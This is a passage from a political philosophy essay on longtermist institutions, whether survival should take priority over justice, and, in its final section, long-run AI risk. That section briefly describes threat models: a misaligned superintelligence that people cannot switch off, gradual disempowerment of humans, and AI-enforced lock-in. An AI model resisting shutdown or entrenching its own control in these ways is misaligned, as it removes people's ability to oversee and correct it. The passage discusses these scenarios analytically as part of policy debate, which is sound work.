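The Inter-American Court of Human Rights went further in an opinion published the same month, recognising a right to a healthy climate that protects later generations as well as the living. A narrow majority added that the ban on conduct causing irreversible damage to the ecosystems on which life depends is so basic that no state may set it aside. This is the closest these decisions come to a legal rule against existential catastrophe, though the court was considering only the environment.

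Such rulings might be difficult to use against other catastrophic risks. The German judges could use scientists' estimates of how much carbon a country may still emit, but nobody can calculate a similar limit for dangerous virus experiments. Judges who can't measure a danger will usually leave it to parliament. Compensation for a laboratory leak will also be of little use by the time somebody can prove in court what harm the leak has done.

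### Designs for something better

Tyler John and the philosopher William MacAskill have proposed four reforms. In *The Long View*, Cargill and John (2021) say these reforms are meant to address uncertainty, bias, governments' tendency to abandon their own long-term plans, and the incentives that elections create.

John and MacAskill propose that governments first set up research institutions and appoint archivists to study the long-run effects of policy, which should reduce uncertainty about those effects. Finland and Singapore show that such bodies can last and that officials will listen to them. There is much less evidence that governments act on the research when it conflicts with what voters want.

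Posterity impact assessments would make officials look at effects they would otherwise overlook. They resemble Thompson's impact statement, and Wales has tried something similar across its whole public sector. Auditors' findings suggest that the Welsh duty changes how some officials think and that others ignore it. Careless assessments would be especially hard to catch with catastrophic risk, because a ministry that writes "negligible" will almost always turn out to be right.

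Futures assemblies would ask ordinary citizens to consider what future generations need. Since their members don't have to win elections, they can recommend things that an elected politician would find politically risky. The experiments in Japan offer some support for the idea, but an assembly still has to persuade the people outside it. British Columbia's assembly on electoral reform put its proposal to a referendum in 2005, and it failed because nearly 58 percent of voters backed it and the government had set the threshold at 60 percent.

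The most ambitious proposal is a separate legislative house for future generations, meant to have the power that the other three lack. No country has one, and the nearest precedent is Israel's short-lived commissioner. A house of parliament would be much harder to abolish than one official, but for the same reason members of the existing parliament would be much less likely to create it.

The political theorist Simon Caney thinks short-termism has too many causes for any one reform to fix it, so in 2016 he proposed five that are meant to support one another. Each government would publish a manifesto explaining how it will deal with long-term problems. Parliament would spend a day each year debating the manifesto and hearing the opposition's alternatives, and would have a committee for the future like Finland's. An independent council of experts would advise both government and parliament.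 Official measures of performance would include long-term effects, so that ministers could get credit for reducing dangers.

If a minister let the country's vaccine stock run down, the council in Caney's package could notice, the committee could question her, and the opposition could attack her for breaking her manifesto. The package gives politicians who want power a reason to care about the future, and it doesn't require anyone to have a veto. Finland is good evidence for one of the package's five parts. Nobody has tried all five together, so the claim that they would reinforce each other is untested.

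Jones and colleagues, working in Cambridge, deliberately made modest proposals for Britain. They wanted an informal all-party group of members of parliament, a panel of experts from research institutes, and a duty on the government to describe each bill's long-term risks in the notes that accompany it. Parliament could create a formal select committee once there was enough support. They chose this order to avoid the mistake they saw in Israel and Hungary, where the office got strong powers before it had enough political support. They admit that these steps may be far too small for the danger.

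The informal group now exists, and Natalie Jones helped to set it up. Cargill and John report that, with the equivalent of one full-time employee for a year, it attracted 75 parliamentarians and helped persuade parliament to set up a committee on how Britain assesses and manages risk. It also supported Lord Bird's bill to bring something like the Welsh Act to the whole United Kingdom, but the bill didn't become law. In December 2021 the House of Lords committee on risk published a long report on how the country should prepare for extreme risks, including pandemics. The report based its case largely on the harm Covid-19 had just done to people already alive.

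## Whether survival should come before justice

A government that stockpiles vaccines doesn't usually have to choose between keeping people alive and treating them fairly, because the vaccines serve both aims. It does have to choose if it pays for them by closing the hospitals in its poorest district. A minister who defends the closures might say that survival comes first, but that could mean several things.

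### Four claims about survival

She may mean only that survival is a precondition of justice, since people must be alive to have fair courts or decent wages. A much stronger claim is that survival has lexical priority, so the state must secure it completely before justice counts at all. Or she may think that survival outweighs justice only when a grave danger is close. The most radical claim is that survival should replace justice as the aim of politics, so fairness matters only when it helps keep people alive.

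Almost everyone accepts that survival is a precondition of justice, but none of the other claims about its priority follows from this. A state should still pursue justice before it is certain that humanity will survive. In an emergency, it may divert money from reducing injustice to preventing catastrophe, but it doesn't follow that it may take what belongs to others. Nor does the fact that justice requires survival make survival the purpose of a society.

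Justice may also be a precondition of survival. People who think their rulers cheat them may hide an outbreak or refuse a vaccine. If every precondition took priority over whatever depends on it, survival and justice would each take priority over the other.

Another problem with lexical priority is that no government can reduce the risk of catastrophe to zero. Suppose a country of 60 million people has a public budget of £500 billion a year and faces a one in a thousand chance each year of a disaster that would kill everyone in the country. The government can halve that chance for £1 billion a year, and each further halving costs twice as much as the one before.

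| Halving | Extra cost a year | Yearly chance afterwards | Lives saved a year, on average | Cost per life |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First | £1 billion | 1 in 2,000 | 30,000 | £33,000 |
| Second | £2 billion | 1 in 4,000 | 15,000 | £133,000 |
| Fourth | £8 billion | 1 in 16,000 | 3,750 | £2.1 million |
| Sixth | £32 billion | 1 in 64,000 | about 940 | £34 million |
| Eighth | £128 billion | 1 in 256,000 | about 230 | £550 million |

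The first few halvings of the risk are good value. But a government that gives survival lexical priority must buy the first eight, for £255 billion a year, and then spend the remaining £245 billion on as much of the ninth as it can afford. It must do this even though, long before that point, it could save far more lives by spending the money on ambulances. It can pay for courts, schools and pensions only if they reduce the risk.

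A defender could say that survival has priority only until the risk falls to a tolerable level, such as 1 in 16,000 a year. That is sensible, but she then has to explain why the government should stop there. The obvious reason is that the next £16 billion would do more good, or do it more fairly, elsewhere, but giving that reason means weighing survival against other goals instead of putting it first. Rawls's priority for basic needs avoids this problem because a state can fully meet those needs, for example by feeding everyone.

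Replacing justice with survival altogether would have odd results even when the fair option saves just as many lives. Suppose two ways of rationing a vaccine would save the same number of people, but one leaves out an unpopular minority. A government that gave survival lexical priority over justice could still choose the fair method to break the tie, but one that cared only about survival would have no reason to prefer it. The claim about emergencies is much easier to defend.

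### Williams, Jonas and Ophuls

Following Hobbes, the British philosopher Bernard Williams wrote in *Realism and Moralism in Political Theory*, an essay published posthumously in 2005, that the first political question is how to secure order, safety, trust and the conditions of cooperation. It comes first because people cannot raise or settle any other political question until they have some answer to this one. He added that no answer is permanent, so every government has to keep solving the problem.

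Williams immediately attached a condition to this claim that survival is a precondition. People need a state because they are afraid of one another, so a state that terrorises them is part of the problem. A state must be able to justify its power to each person it rules, and their acceptance of the justification doesn't count if the state's own power produced it. Sparta kept order, but it treated the Helots, a people it had conquered and forced to work its land, as enemies. Williams thought Sparta could not claim legitimate authority over them.

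On this view, the residents of the poorest district may ask what the minister's programme offers them. She might satisfy them by showing that they too will be safer and that nobody else could have paid, but not if she spared richer districts because more people there vote. But people not yet born cannot demand a justification, so Williams's question is only about the safety of people the state already rules.

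The philosopher Hans Jonas was more concerned with later generations. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he argued that people should act so that the effects of their actions are compatible with the permanence of genuine human life. He thought our first duty is to ensure that humanity exists, and that we don't owe this to particular future people. This would explain why even a painless extinction is wrong. His evidence for such duties was the newborn baby, who merely by breathing makes a demand on the people around it. The example is powerful, but unlike future people, the baby already exists.

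Jonas also proposed that decisions under uncertainty should give more weight to predictions of disaster than to predictions of success. He thought a leader may risk a nation's existence to escape a supreme evil, but nobody may risk humanity's existence to make life better. This rule comes close to lexical priority, and it fails when every option carries some risk. If even a tiny chance of extinction counts as risking humanity's existence, the rule forbids both opening a virus laboratory, which might leak a plague, and closing it, which might leave the world without a vaccine.

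Jonas wanted human life to remain "genuine", so he would not have accepted a future in which people were safe but enslaved. Yet he reluctantly concluded that democracies might be unable to impose the sacrifices he thought necessary, and that a well-informed tyranny might do better, at least for a time.

In *Ecology and the Politics of Scarcity* (1977), the American political scientist William Ophuls argued that liberal democracy had grown up during a few centuries of unusual abundance, when governments could calm disputes over who got what by making everyone richer. As resources ran short, he thought, people who pursued their own interests would destroy what they shared, so they would need rulers who understood ecology. He compared society to a ship and said that the more dangerous the voyage, the stronger the case for giving command to the few people who know how to sail.

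But passengers usually agree on where they want to go, and can find out whether the captain has a licence. It is much harder to tell whether a ruler's experts are right if nobody may contradict them. In the late 1970s Song Jian, a Chinese missile scientist, borrowed methods from European work on the limits to growth. He calculated that if Chinese women went on having three children each, the population would pass four billion by 2080. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh has shown how much his work helped persuade China's leaders to adopt the one-child policy in 1980.

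But the average number of children per woman had already fallen from nearly six to under three during the 1970s, so there was little reason to expect it to stay at three. Officials forced many women to have abortions or be sterilised. The policy lasted for 35 years, and China's population is now shrinking. One case doesn't prove that experts always fail when they have this much power, but Song was the kind of expert Ophuls wanted in charge, and he had no opposition to correct him.

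### Legitimacy in an emergency

In *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change*, Mittiga (2022) gives a more careful defence of putting survival first. He distinguishes foundational legitimacy, which depends on whether a government can keep its people safe, from contingent legitimacy, which depends on whether it uses its power in acceptable ways, for example by respecting democracy and rights. A government can have both in normal times, but Mittiga thinks that safety comes first if the two conflict in an emergency.

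Mittiga's example is Covid-19, when many people accepted severe limits on travel and meetings as legitimate. He argues that climate change threatens public safety even more, so legitimacy may require a similarly authoritarian response. He has discussed limiting meat consumption and barring people with a record of climate denial from public office. But he does not welcome this prospect, and concludes that governments should act early so that they never face a crisis that only authoritarian power can resolve.

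In *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, Schmidt and Barrett (2023) doubt that legitimacy works this way. Many theorists agree that a state can lose its legitimacy by behaving very badly, but few think it can gain legitimacy by doing enough good. A stranger who breaks into your house to put out a fire may be justified, but that doesn't give him authority over your household. Similarly, an emergency might justify a particular measure without giving the government a general right to rule by decree.

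They also object that a permanent state of emergency should alarm anyone who cares about later generations. Lockdowns lasted weeks or months at a time, and in most democracies the legislature or the courts could end them. But the danger from climate change will last for many decades. A government that held emergency powers for that long could silence its critics, and people born under it might never be able to take those powers back.

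Another reply, ZNetwork's *Eco Authoritarianism or Real Upgraded Democracy*, uses Mittiga's terms to reach the opposite conclusion. It argues that Western states have failed to act on the climate because they are not really democratic. If so, more democracy would make people safer, and the two parts of legitimacy would not conflict. *Democratic Legitimacy despite Climate Emergency*, a self-published essay, argues that ensuring survival cannot be the foundation of legitimacy. That conclusion has some force, because no government has ever kept all its citizens alive. Mittiga needs a standard of reasonable safety, and setting one requires him to decide whose safety counts and what other people may have to give up for it.

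In a 2025 exchange in the *Journal of Democracy*, Nomi Lazar and Jeremy Wallace argued that emergency powers are inherently dangerous and that states should not use authoritarian ones against climate change. Mittiga (2025), in *How to Confront No Ordinary Danger*, replied that climate change is a genuine emergency, but he rejected both pure authoritarianism and Western democracy as it stands. He proposed activism and citizens' climate assemblies, which he thinks may need to be more democratic in some ways and more authoritarian in others. Lazar and Wallace, in *A Reply to Our Critics* (2025), answered that they had not invented the authoritarian position to attack it.

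If an assembly recommended rationing meat and parliament could refuse, the assembly would be an ordinary part of democratic government. If the assembly could overrule parliament, Mittiga would have to appeal to the emergency again, and someone would have to decide when the emergency was over.

### Whether justice requires democracy

Porter and Gibbons go further than Mittiga by questioning whether justice requires democracy even in calm and prosperous times. They think Rawls's parties would fear existential risk and know some general facts about how democracies work. Learning about politics takes a lot of effort, and one vote hardly ever changes the result, so most voters stay ignorant. Voters also have little reason to correct their own biases, and may lose friends if they do. Porter and Gibbons also point to short-termism, the bias towards the living that Thompson calls presentism.

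The parties would therefore doubt that democracy always minimizes existential risk, and this would give them a reason not to make equal political liberty, such as the equal right to vote and stand for office, a requirement of justice. Porter and Gibbons would instead let societies experiment with different systems, which they call political experimentalism. A society might reduce the influence of badly informed voters, perhaps by giving more votes to people who pass a test. It might also choose legislators by lot, so that they need not worry about re-election.

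Dictatorship would still be unjust, because any permitted system would have to meet all of Rawls's other requirements, including freedom of conscience, fair access to jobs and the difference principle. Porter and Gibbons point out that Rawls already accepts some political inequality, since he allows judges to strike down laws that a majority supports. More generally, he allows unequal liberty if the people with less of it would accept this in return for better protection of their other liberties. Porter and Gibbons think people might also accept unequal liberty in return for a lower risk of extinction.

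They present this only as a reason for the parties to reject the requirement of democracy, not as a final verdict. They don't claim to know that any other system would be safer, or even that democracy is not the safest. They also leave aside the other arguments for equal votes, the most important of which is that equal votes support citizens' self-respect.

To explain why doubt might be enough, they describe a man named Forrest who is about to bet on several races when he sees one of the horses, a colt, hobble past with three legs in casts. The other horses may be in even worse shape, but unless Forrest has evidence of that, he has reason to doubt that the colt will win every race. However, the colt has finished races before, while hardly any modern state has tried a liberal system without equal votes, so the parties know much less about such systems than most gamblers know about horses.

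Defenders of democracy sometimes reply with a theorem of the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. Suppose 101 people vote on a yes-or-no question that has a right answer, and each has a 55 percent chance of being right, independently of the others. The majority will be right about 84 percent of the time. With 1,001 voters, it will be right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But if each voter has only a 45 percent chance of being right, a majority of 101 will be right about 16 percent of the time, and adding voters will lower that figure further.

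Porter and Gibbons suspect that voters are often less than 50 percent likely to be right, especially about questions as complicated as existential risk. Schmidt and Barrett suggest that nobody may be very good at judging the distant future, with experts hardly better than anyone else. In that case, a large and varied group might still be the best judge available. For dangers that have never happened, this seems at least as plausible as the idea that a test could identify the people who understand them.

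Experiments with voting rights would also be hard to evaluate. A country with a one-in-a-thousand risk of disaster each year has a 61 percent chance of going five hundred years without one, so a system that halved the risk might look no better. Because nobody can wait for catastrophes to find out which systems prevent them, Porter and Gibbons suggest judging systems by how well they promote informed, rational and long-term decisions in general.

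Some experiments would also be hard to stop. If a country gave extra votes to educated people and the results were poor, those people would have the most say over whether to continue. Poorer citizens would have less power to defend the difference principle, which is supposed to guarantee that political inequality benefits them. A second chamber chosen by lot, with a fixed term and no power to extend it, would be much safer to try.

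### What different regimes have done

The record of existing governments is evidence about whether rulers who don't have to face voters or a free press protect people better, but it can't settle whether some untried liberal system would be safer than democracy.

The economist Amartya Sen argued that no substantial famine has ever occurred in a working democracy with a relatively free press. The Chinese famine of 1959 to 1961 killed tens of millions of people while local officials reported invented harvests, and no newspaper or opposition party could contradict them. India has had no comparable famine since independence. But Sen and Jean Drèze also pointed out that India's ordinary death rate was so much higher than China's that every eight years or so the excess deaths in India outnumbered the deaths in the Chinese famine.

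So democracy seems to help most with disasters that people can see. When a newspaper prints photographs of starving villagers, the minister responsible may lose her job. An engineered plague that hasn't happened yet can't be photographed, and in that respect it is more like the chronic hunger that Indian voters tolerated.

Research on natural disasters is consistent with this. Matthew Kahn compared 73 countries from 1980 to 2002 and found that democracies suffered fewer deaths from natural disasters. But Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters reward presidents for spending on disaster relief but not on preparation, even though a dollar spent on preparation prevents an estimated $15 of later damage. That supports what Porter and Gibbons say about short-sighted voters, though it doesn't show that unelected rulers prepare any better.

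China and the democracies both had mixed results with Covid-19. In early January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about the new disease. China then kept deaths very low for almost three years with strict lockdowns. It dropped them abruptly in December 2022, when many of its oldest people were not fully vaccinated, and probably more than a million people died within a few months. Among democracies, New Zealand did very well, but the United States lost more than a million people.

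Schmidt and Barrett know of only one systematic attempt to measure how well governments pursue long-term goals, an index by the writer Roman Krznaric. Democracies tend to score much higher on it, but this doesn't show that democracy caused the difference. Porter and Gibbons note that many scholars credit the peace and prosperity of democracies to liberal institutions, such as secure rights and open trade, rather than to elections. They also cite research suggesting that democracies do better on environmental problems mainly when the problems are local and technically easy to solve.

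In *Confronting Our Common Enemy*, Hafner-Burton and colleagues (2025) agree with Lazar and Wallace that authoritarianism is not the answer to climate change, but they don't think regime type is the main obstacle. Companies that profit from carbon can capture policy in both democracies and autocracies. *Can Autocracy Handle Climate Change* (2024) notes that authoritarian countries produce a growing share of the world's emissions and that researchers have paid them too little attention.

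This record is poor evidence for Ophuls's case for rule by captains. Governments that could punish people for bringing bad news made several of these disasters worse. It is less clear that every citizen needs an equal vote, since a free press and independent courts may provide much of the protection against such governments. That leaves room for the cautious experiments Porter and Gibbons want to allow, as long as critics can still expose a failed experiment and citizens can still end it.

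### Justice as protection from catastrophe

A state that puts justice first would not let its people die for the sake of fairness. McLaughlin (2024), in *Existential Risk, Climate Change, and Nonideal Justice*, asks why philosophers who write about climate justice rarely mention extinction, while climate protesters mention it constantly. He answers that the philosophers' standards already rule out much smaller harms. One of the least demanding standards is that climate change must not set back efforts to end global poverty, which may mean keeping warming to 1.5°C. A state that meets this standard doesn't need a separate rule against warming severe enough to cause extinction.

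But governments are breaking the limit, which makes the worst outcomes possible again. Philosophers can no longer assume that governments have prevented those outcomes by acting justly. McLaughlin considers whether the risk of extinction then adds a further wrong to the suffering that climate change causes. Some philosophers think humanity has a value of its own, which each generation has reason to preserve. McLaughlin doubts that this adds much, because climate change could not cause extinction without also causing suffering on a scale that already gives us stronger reasons to prevent it. He also worries that people who try to describe what is valuable about humanity will only describe their own culture.

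He is more sympathetic to Samuel Scheffler, an American philosopher who imagined everyone becoming infertile. Nobody would die early, but Scheffler thought that most people would lose interest in much of what they do, because it matters to them partly because they expect it to continue. If he is right, even a painless extinction would wrong the living, and it could count as unjust under a theory of justice that doesn't appeal to people who never exist. The evidence so far is mixed. In an international survey, many young people said they felt that humanity was doomed, but their distress had not generally turned into the complete despair that Scheffler predicted. His argument also depends on people knowing what is coming, so it gives no objection to an extinction that nobody expects.

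McLaughlin thinks the risk of catastrophe matters most for what people are justified in doing when governments fail. The Swedish writer Andreas Malm argues that the scale of the danger justifies sabotage, such as letting down the tyres of large cars. His argument resembles Mittiga's claim about emergencies, but applies to citizens instead of the state. It raises the same worry that anyone who says humanity is at stake may feel free to ignore the usual limits. McLaughlin leaves open how far protesters may go. But he notes that Rawls's requirement that lawbreakers be peaceful and accept their punishment applies only in a nearly just society, and he doubts that the big polluters qualify.

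Natalie Jones (2023), in *Beyond 'Error and Terror'*, makes the stronger claim that injustice helps cause catastrophic risk and makes it harder to reduce. She thinks researchers have concentrated on individuals who make mistakes or want to kill, and have paid too little attention to who benefits from a danger and who suffers from it. Between 1990 and 2015, the richest tenth of the world's people produced 52 percent of carbon emissions, and the poorest half produced 7 percent. The countries most exposed to the damage tend to be poor and to have emitted very little.

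These figures show that the burden is unfair, but not that the unfairness causes the warming. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by the same amount whoever emits it, so eight billion people with equal emissions could do just as much damage. Jones is more convincing about why the world has been slow to respond. Rich countries asked poor ones to cut emissions without offering enough help, and poor countries refused because they needed to develop. By 2018 developing countries were spending an average of more than a tenth of their public revenue on debt, leaving less for clean power or flood defences. Foreign investors can also use trade and investment agreements to challenge new environmental rules.

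Climate policies can create injustices of their own. Jones mentions dams that drove people from their homes and biofuels that raised the price of food. If a government ignores such effects, the people who bear them may block its next policy. Almost all of her evidence is about climate change, though, and she calls for more research on other dangers. Nuclear war may be different, since the countries most able to start one are among the most powerful, and a fairer world economy would not obviously make them less afraid of each other.

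### Priority for the worst off

Another way to put justice first is to give priority to people who are badly off, whenever they live. Rendall (2011), in *Climate Change and the Threat of Disaster*, rejects an absolute version of this rule. If climate change threatened to kill a hundred people, absolute priority might require a government to save them even if the same money could lift a million people out of desperate poverty. Giving justice lexical priority over survival would fail for a similar reason to giving survival lexical priority over justice. No society is perfectly just, so a state that had to end all injustice first would never get to protective measures such as buying vaccines.

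Rendall wants governments to minimise expected deprivation, which depends on how many people might fall below a decent standard of living, how likely this is, and how far they would fall. Suppose 100 billion people will live over the next thousand years, and a government can either lift one billion people out of poverty now or spend the same money reducing the chance of a lasting collapse that would leave 90 billion people equally poor. Cutting that chance by one percentage point would prevent 900 million cases of poverty on average, so the government should help the living. But if it can cut the chance by two points, it would prevent 1.8 billion cases and should try to prevent the collapse instead.

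So a theory concerned entirely with the worst off can imply that today's poor should give way. Rendall accepts this. He thinks rich countries should pay to prevent catastrophic climate change, but that if they refuse, the world should act even at the expense of poor countries, a position close to closing the hospitals in the poorest district.

He would rather have future people pay part of the cost. If the world avoids catastrophe, they will probably be richer than we are, so a government could borrow to pay for protection and let them repay the debt. Unlike the taxpayers who inherited Mobutu's debts, they would get most of the benefit of the loan. The work would still require engineers and materials today, but a government could divert these from other investments so that people alive now, especially the poor, would not have to consume less.

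Rendall sets extinction aside, and his measure can't easily deal with it, because people who never exist are never deprived. If humanity could expect a future of hunger, dying out painlessly might reduce the expected deprivation.

### Where the two views conflict

Schmidt and Barrett set out an argument for putting the far future ahead of justice. When the stakes are very high, consequences largely outweigh other moral considerations. The stakes are very high for institutions that affect the distant future, because so many people may live then. So consequences should largely determine which of these institutions we choose. Many defenders of rights accept something like the first premise. Even Robert Nozick, who thought rights strictly limit what a state may do, left open whether it could violate them to avoid "catastrophic moral horror".

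The step about numbers is easier to resist. Some philosophers think that no number of small harms can outweigh a very large harm to one person. Others agree with Narveson that bringing happy people into existence is neither good nor bad. Schmidt and Barrett don't regard these objections as decisive, but they find that the conflict between justice and the far future is often smaller than it looks. A pandemic does the most harm to people who are already disadvantaged, so preparing for one serves both aims. States that respect rights and share power may also be better at correcting their mistakes.

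They think a real disagreement remains about extinction, because it leaves no later people to whom anyone has failed in a duty of justice. If we instead had a general duty to reduce injustice wherever it occurs, we would have a reason to cause extinction, because it would end all injustice. If the duty were to promote justice, we might have to create more people so that there is more justice among them, which is almost as strange. Jonas's duty to ensure that humanity exists and Scheffler's claim about the living avoid these problems, because neither depends on justice to later people.

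Governments are much more likely to find that the cheapest protection hurts a particular group than to have to choose between a painless extinction and a fair society, a choice few will ever face. The minister who wants to close the hospitals could usually raise taxes on richer people or borrow the money instead. If she can, the emergency doesn't justify the closures, because the country can survive with the hospitals open.

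Sometimes there is no such alternative. If a deadly disease breaks out in one town, a government may have to stop people from leaving, and some who might have escaped will die. Most people would accept this, so survival can outweigh an important freedom in an emergency. But the state would still owe the townspeople food, doctors and some compensation. If survival had lexical priority, the state would owe them these things only to the extent that providing them helped contain the disease.

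In August 2014 the Liberian government tried to contain Ebola by sealing off West Point, a slum in the capital with tens of thousands of residents. Food prices rose sharply, residents clashed with soldiers, and a fifteen-year-old boy died after soldiers opened fire. Officials escorted a local commissioner and her family out, while other residents bribed their way past the guards. The quarantine failed to keep people in partly because it was unfair. The government lifted it after ten days.

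## How the dispute applies to long-run AI risk

Ebola threatened people who were already alive, so the Liberian government needed no theory about future generations to see why it should act. The same may be true of artificial intelligence. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs about a letter from the AI Security Institute (2026), the government body that tests advanced AI models. The institute's staff thought, with great uncertainty, that AI could improve faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They also saw "no reliable evidence" that present safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

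### A danger to people now alive

One worry in the letter is that AI systems may soon build better AI systems with little or no human help. That could lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. A superintelligence with the wrong goals might kill everyone, and people might be unable to switch it off.

Nobody can measure the chance that AI will cause a global catastrophe. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) cites a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, Evan Hubinger, who works on aligning Anthropic's models with what people want, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. These are informed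 guesses, and other experts think the danger is negligible.

But even a much lower figure would matter to a government that counted only living people. Suppose Hubinger's estimate is a hundred times too high, so the true chance is 0.1 percent. Removing a tenth of that risk would save 33,000 American lives on average, worth about $230 billion at the $7 million per life that Shulman and Thornley use. A Hobbesian sovereign would also have to take the danger seriously, because a child born in 2026 needs protection until about 2100.

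### Control lost a little at a time

A state that protected only its living citizens might leave later people a world they could not govern. Suppose that every decade, governments and companies hand AI systems 5 percent of the decisions people still make, because the systems decide faster and more cheaply. Someone who lives for eighty years sees the share of decisions made by people fall from 100 percent to 66 percent, and may think that better medicine and lower taxes make up for the loss. After five hundred years, the share is 8 percent.

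Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues called a process like this gradual disempowerment in 2025. No generation has to choose the final result, and each step may be sensible for the people who take it. The process may also become harder to reverse over time. A benefits office whose last human caseworker retired thirty years ago can't simply go back to having people decide claims, because nobody there knows how.

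Later people could also lose control suddenly, through lock-in, an arrangement of power or values that they cannot undo. Tyrannies have often ended because the tyrant died or because soldiers and clerks refused to obey, but AI soldiers and clerks need not age or refuse orders. *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that it would be technically possible for institutions run by advanced AI to pursue a fixed set of goals for millions of years. The paper does not show that this will happen.

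Their scenario requires AI that reliably does what its owners want, which safety researchers are also trying to achieve. If they succeed, an accidental catastrophe would be less likely, but a would-be tyrant would have more reliable AI. The living might also accept a benign form of lock-in. A large majority could vote for a constitution that machines would enforce forever, because they thought it was a good one. Hobbes denied that founders could bind their great-grandchildren by a promise, but machines could enforce this constitution on descendants who had never promised to obey it.

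### Forty years or a thousand

The interests of living and future people differ most clearly over gambles. Suppose a woman has 40 years left to live, and superintelligence has a 90 percent chance of curing ageing and giving her 1,000 years, but a 10 percent chance of killing everyone. She would live another 900 years on average if she accepted the gamble, and 40 if she refused. If she cares only about how long she lives, she should accept unless the chance of death is above 96 percent.

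Now suppose that safety researchers could raise humanity's chance of surviving the launch from 90 to 99 percent if everyone waited fifty years. The woman would be dead by then, so waiting would cut her expected remaining life from 900 years to 40. If the launch goes ahead without the wait, as she would prefer, people who would have lived after 2100 face a much greater chance that humanity will have no future, and they gain nothing from her longer life.

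Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, does a similar calculation for everyone alive. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that successful superintelligence would lower everyone's yearly risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old. At that rate people would live about 1,400 years, so an immediate launch would increase their life expectancy as long as the risk of it killing everyone was below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would fall to 33 percent. Bostrom compares launching to risky surgery for a fatal disease, since about 170,000 people already die every day.

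He then considers how long to wait before launch if safety work reduces the risk each year. If the risk is 50 percent now and falls by a tenth of its value each year, then by his formula people alive today should wait about nine years, when the risk will be 19 percent. Another year of work would lower the risk by about 2 percentage points, but each person would have a 2.5 percent chance of dying that year and missing the launch, which roughly offsets the benefit.

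Bostrom leaves the interests of future generations for later work, but we can do a similar calculation for humanity's survival. Waiting carries a risk here too, because a nuclear war or a plague might end humanity first. Excluding AI, Ord's estimate of existential risk per century falls from one in six to about 7 percent. If a successful AI launch ended those other dangers, a planner who cared only about humanity's survival would wait about forty years, until the risk from AI had fallen to 0.7 percent.

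| Launch | Risk from AI at launch | Average years left for someone alive today | Chance that humanity survives |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Now | 50% | 700 | 50% |
| In 9 years | 19% | 910 | 81% |
| In 40 years | 0.7% | 530 | 96% |

Waiting forty years instead of nine would cause living people to lose nearly 400 years of life each, on average, but would make humanity 15 percentage points more likely to survive. Both estimates depend on safety work continuing to succeed at the same rate for decades. Bostrom expects safety progress to be fastest just after the most advanced systems exist and then to slow, so he favours developing them quickly and pausing briefly before using them widely. If safety progress soon stopped, later people would gain less from a long wait.

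Future generations would not necessarily want humanity to give up superintelligence for good. On Ord's figures, other dangers would still add up to a 10 percent risk of catastrophe in about 140 years.

Bostrom also considers giving extra weight to the worst off, and finds that this usually favors an earlier launch. A sick or very poor person has less to lose and may die before a later launch. Rendall used a similar priority to defend protection against a future collapse. They reach opposite conclusions because Bostrom's worst-off people are alive now, whereas many of Rendall's would be born into the collapse.

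An average over living people also hides the difference between risking extinction and losing most people, which matters a great deal to future generations. In Bostrom's model, a 97 percent chance that everyone dies is equivalent to the certain death of 97 percent of people. But in the second case, about 240 million people would survive and could have descendants.

### Who may accept the gamble

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Haggstrom finds Bostrom's paper reckless. He objects that Bostrom's calculations leave out his own concern for future generations. Bostrom does discuss people's concern for others, but he thinks their wishes roughly cancel out, because a grandmother might prefer a later launch for her grandchildren's sake while they might prefer an earlier one for hers. Such wishes can cancel out only among people who are alive at the same time, since people born in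 2200 cannot yet return the concern of someone alive today.

One defence of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* in its forum discussion is that the interests of existing people may be one part of a more plausible view. They might be one caucus in an imaginary "moral parliament" whose other members represent other values. Studying one set of interests separately is a reasonable way to approach a hard question, but a reader who wants to know when to launch superintelligence also needs to consider the other values.

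Haggstrom thinks nobody should launch superintelligence without the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's people. This rule would stop a company from deciding for everyone, but it would not protect future generations from a majority that wanted to live for a thousand years. It would also let that majority risk the lives of everyone who voted against the launch.

Even a few people could impose such a gamble. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity as a whole to accept a risk of a few percent, and found that selfish actors should accept a higher one. A 70-year-old company founder who hopes AGI will let him live for centuries may wait if the risk is 60 percent but launch if a safety technique cuts it to 30 percent.

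Success in extending life would also change the relationship between generations. People who expected to be alive in 3000 would, for the first time, have a selfish reason to care about that year. But long life could also produce a kind of lock-in, even without a tyrant, because the same people might still own most of the property and hold most of the senior jobs. Someone born in 2500 could join an electorate dominated by people born before 2026 who expected to go on living.

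### Rivalry and the national account

A government might refuse the gamble if it had no rivals. Sears examines attempts to make a danger to humanity an international priority. The third case, after atomic energy and biological weapons, is artificial intelligence since 2014, when Bostrom published his book *Superintelligence* and the physicist Stephen Hawking warned that AI could end the human race.

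Since then, leaders have heard AI described both as a threat to humanity and as a contest between nations. In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and company heads signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England acknowledging that AI could cause catastrophic harm.

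The national account has had more effect on the strongest states' actions. In October 2022, the United States began restricting China's access to advanced chips. In the American AI Action Plan of July 2025, President Trump called it "a national security imperative" to keep "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". He later dismissed international guardrails and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

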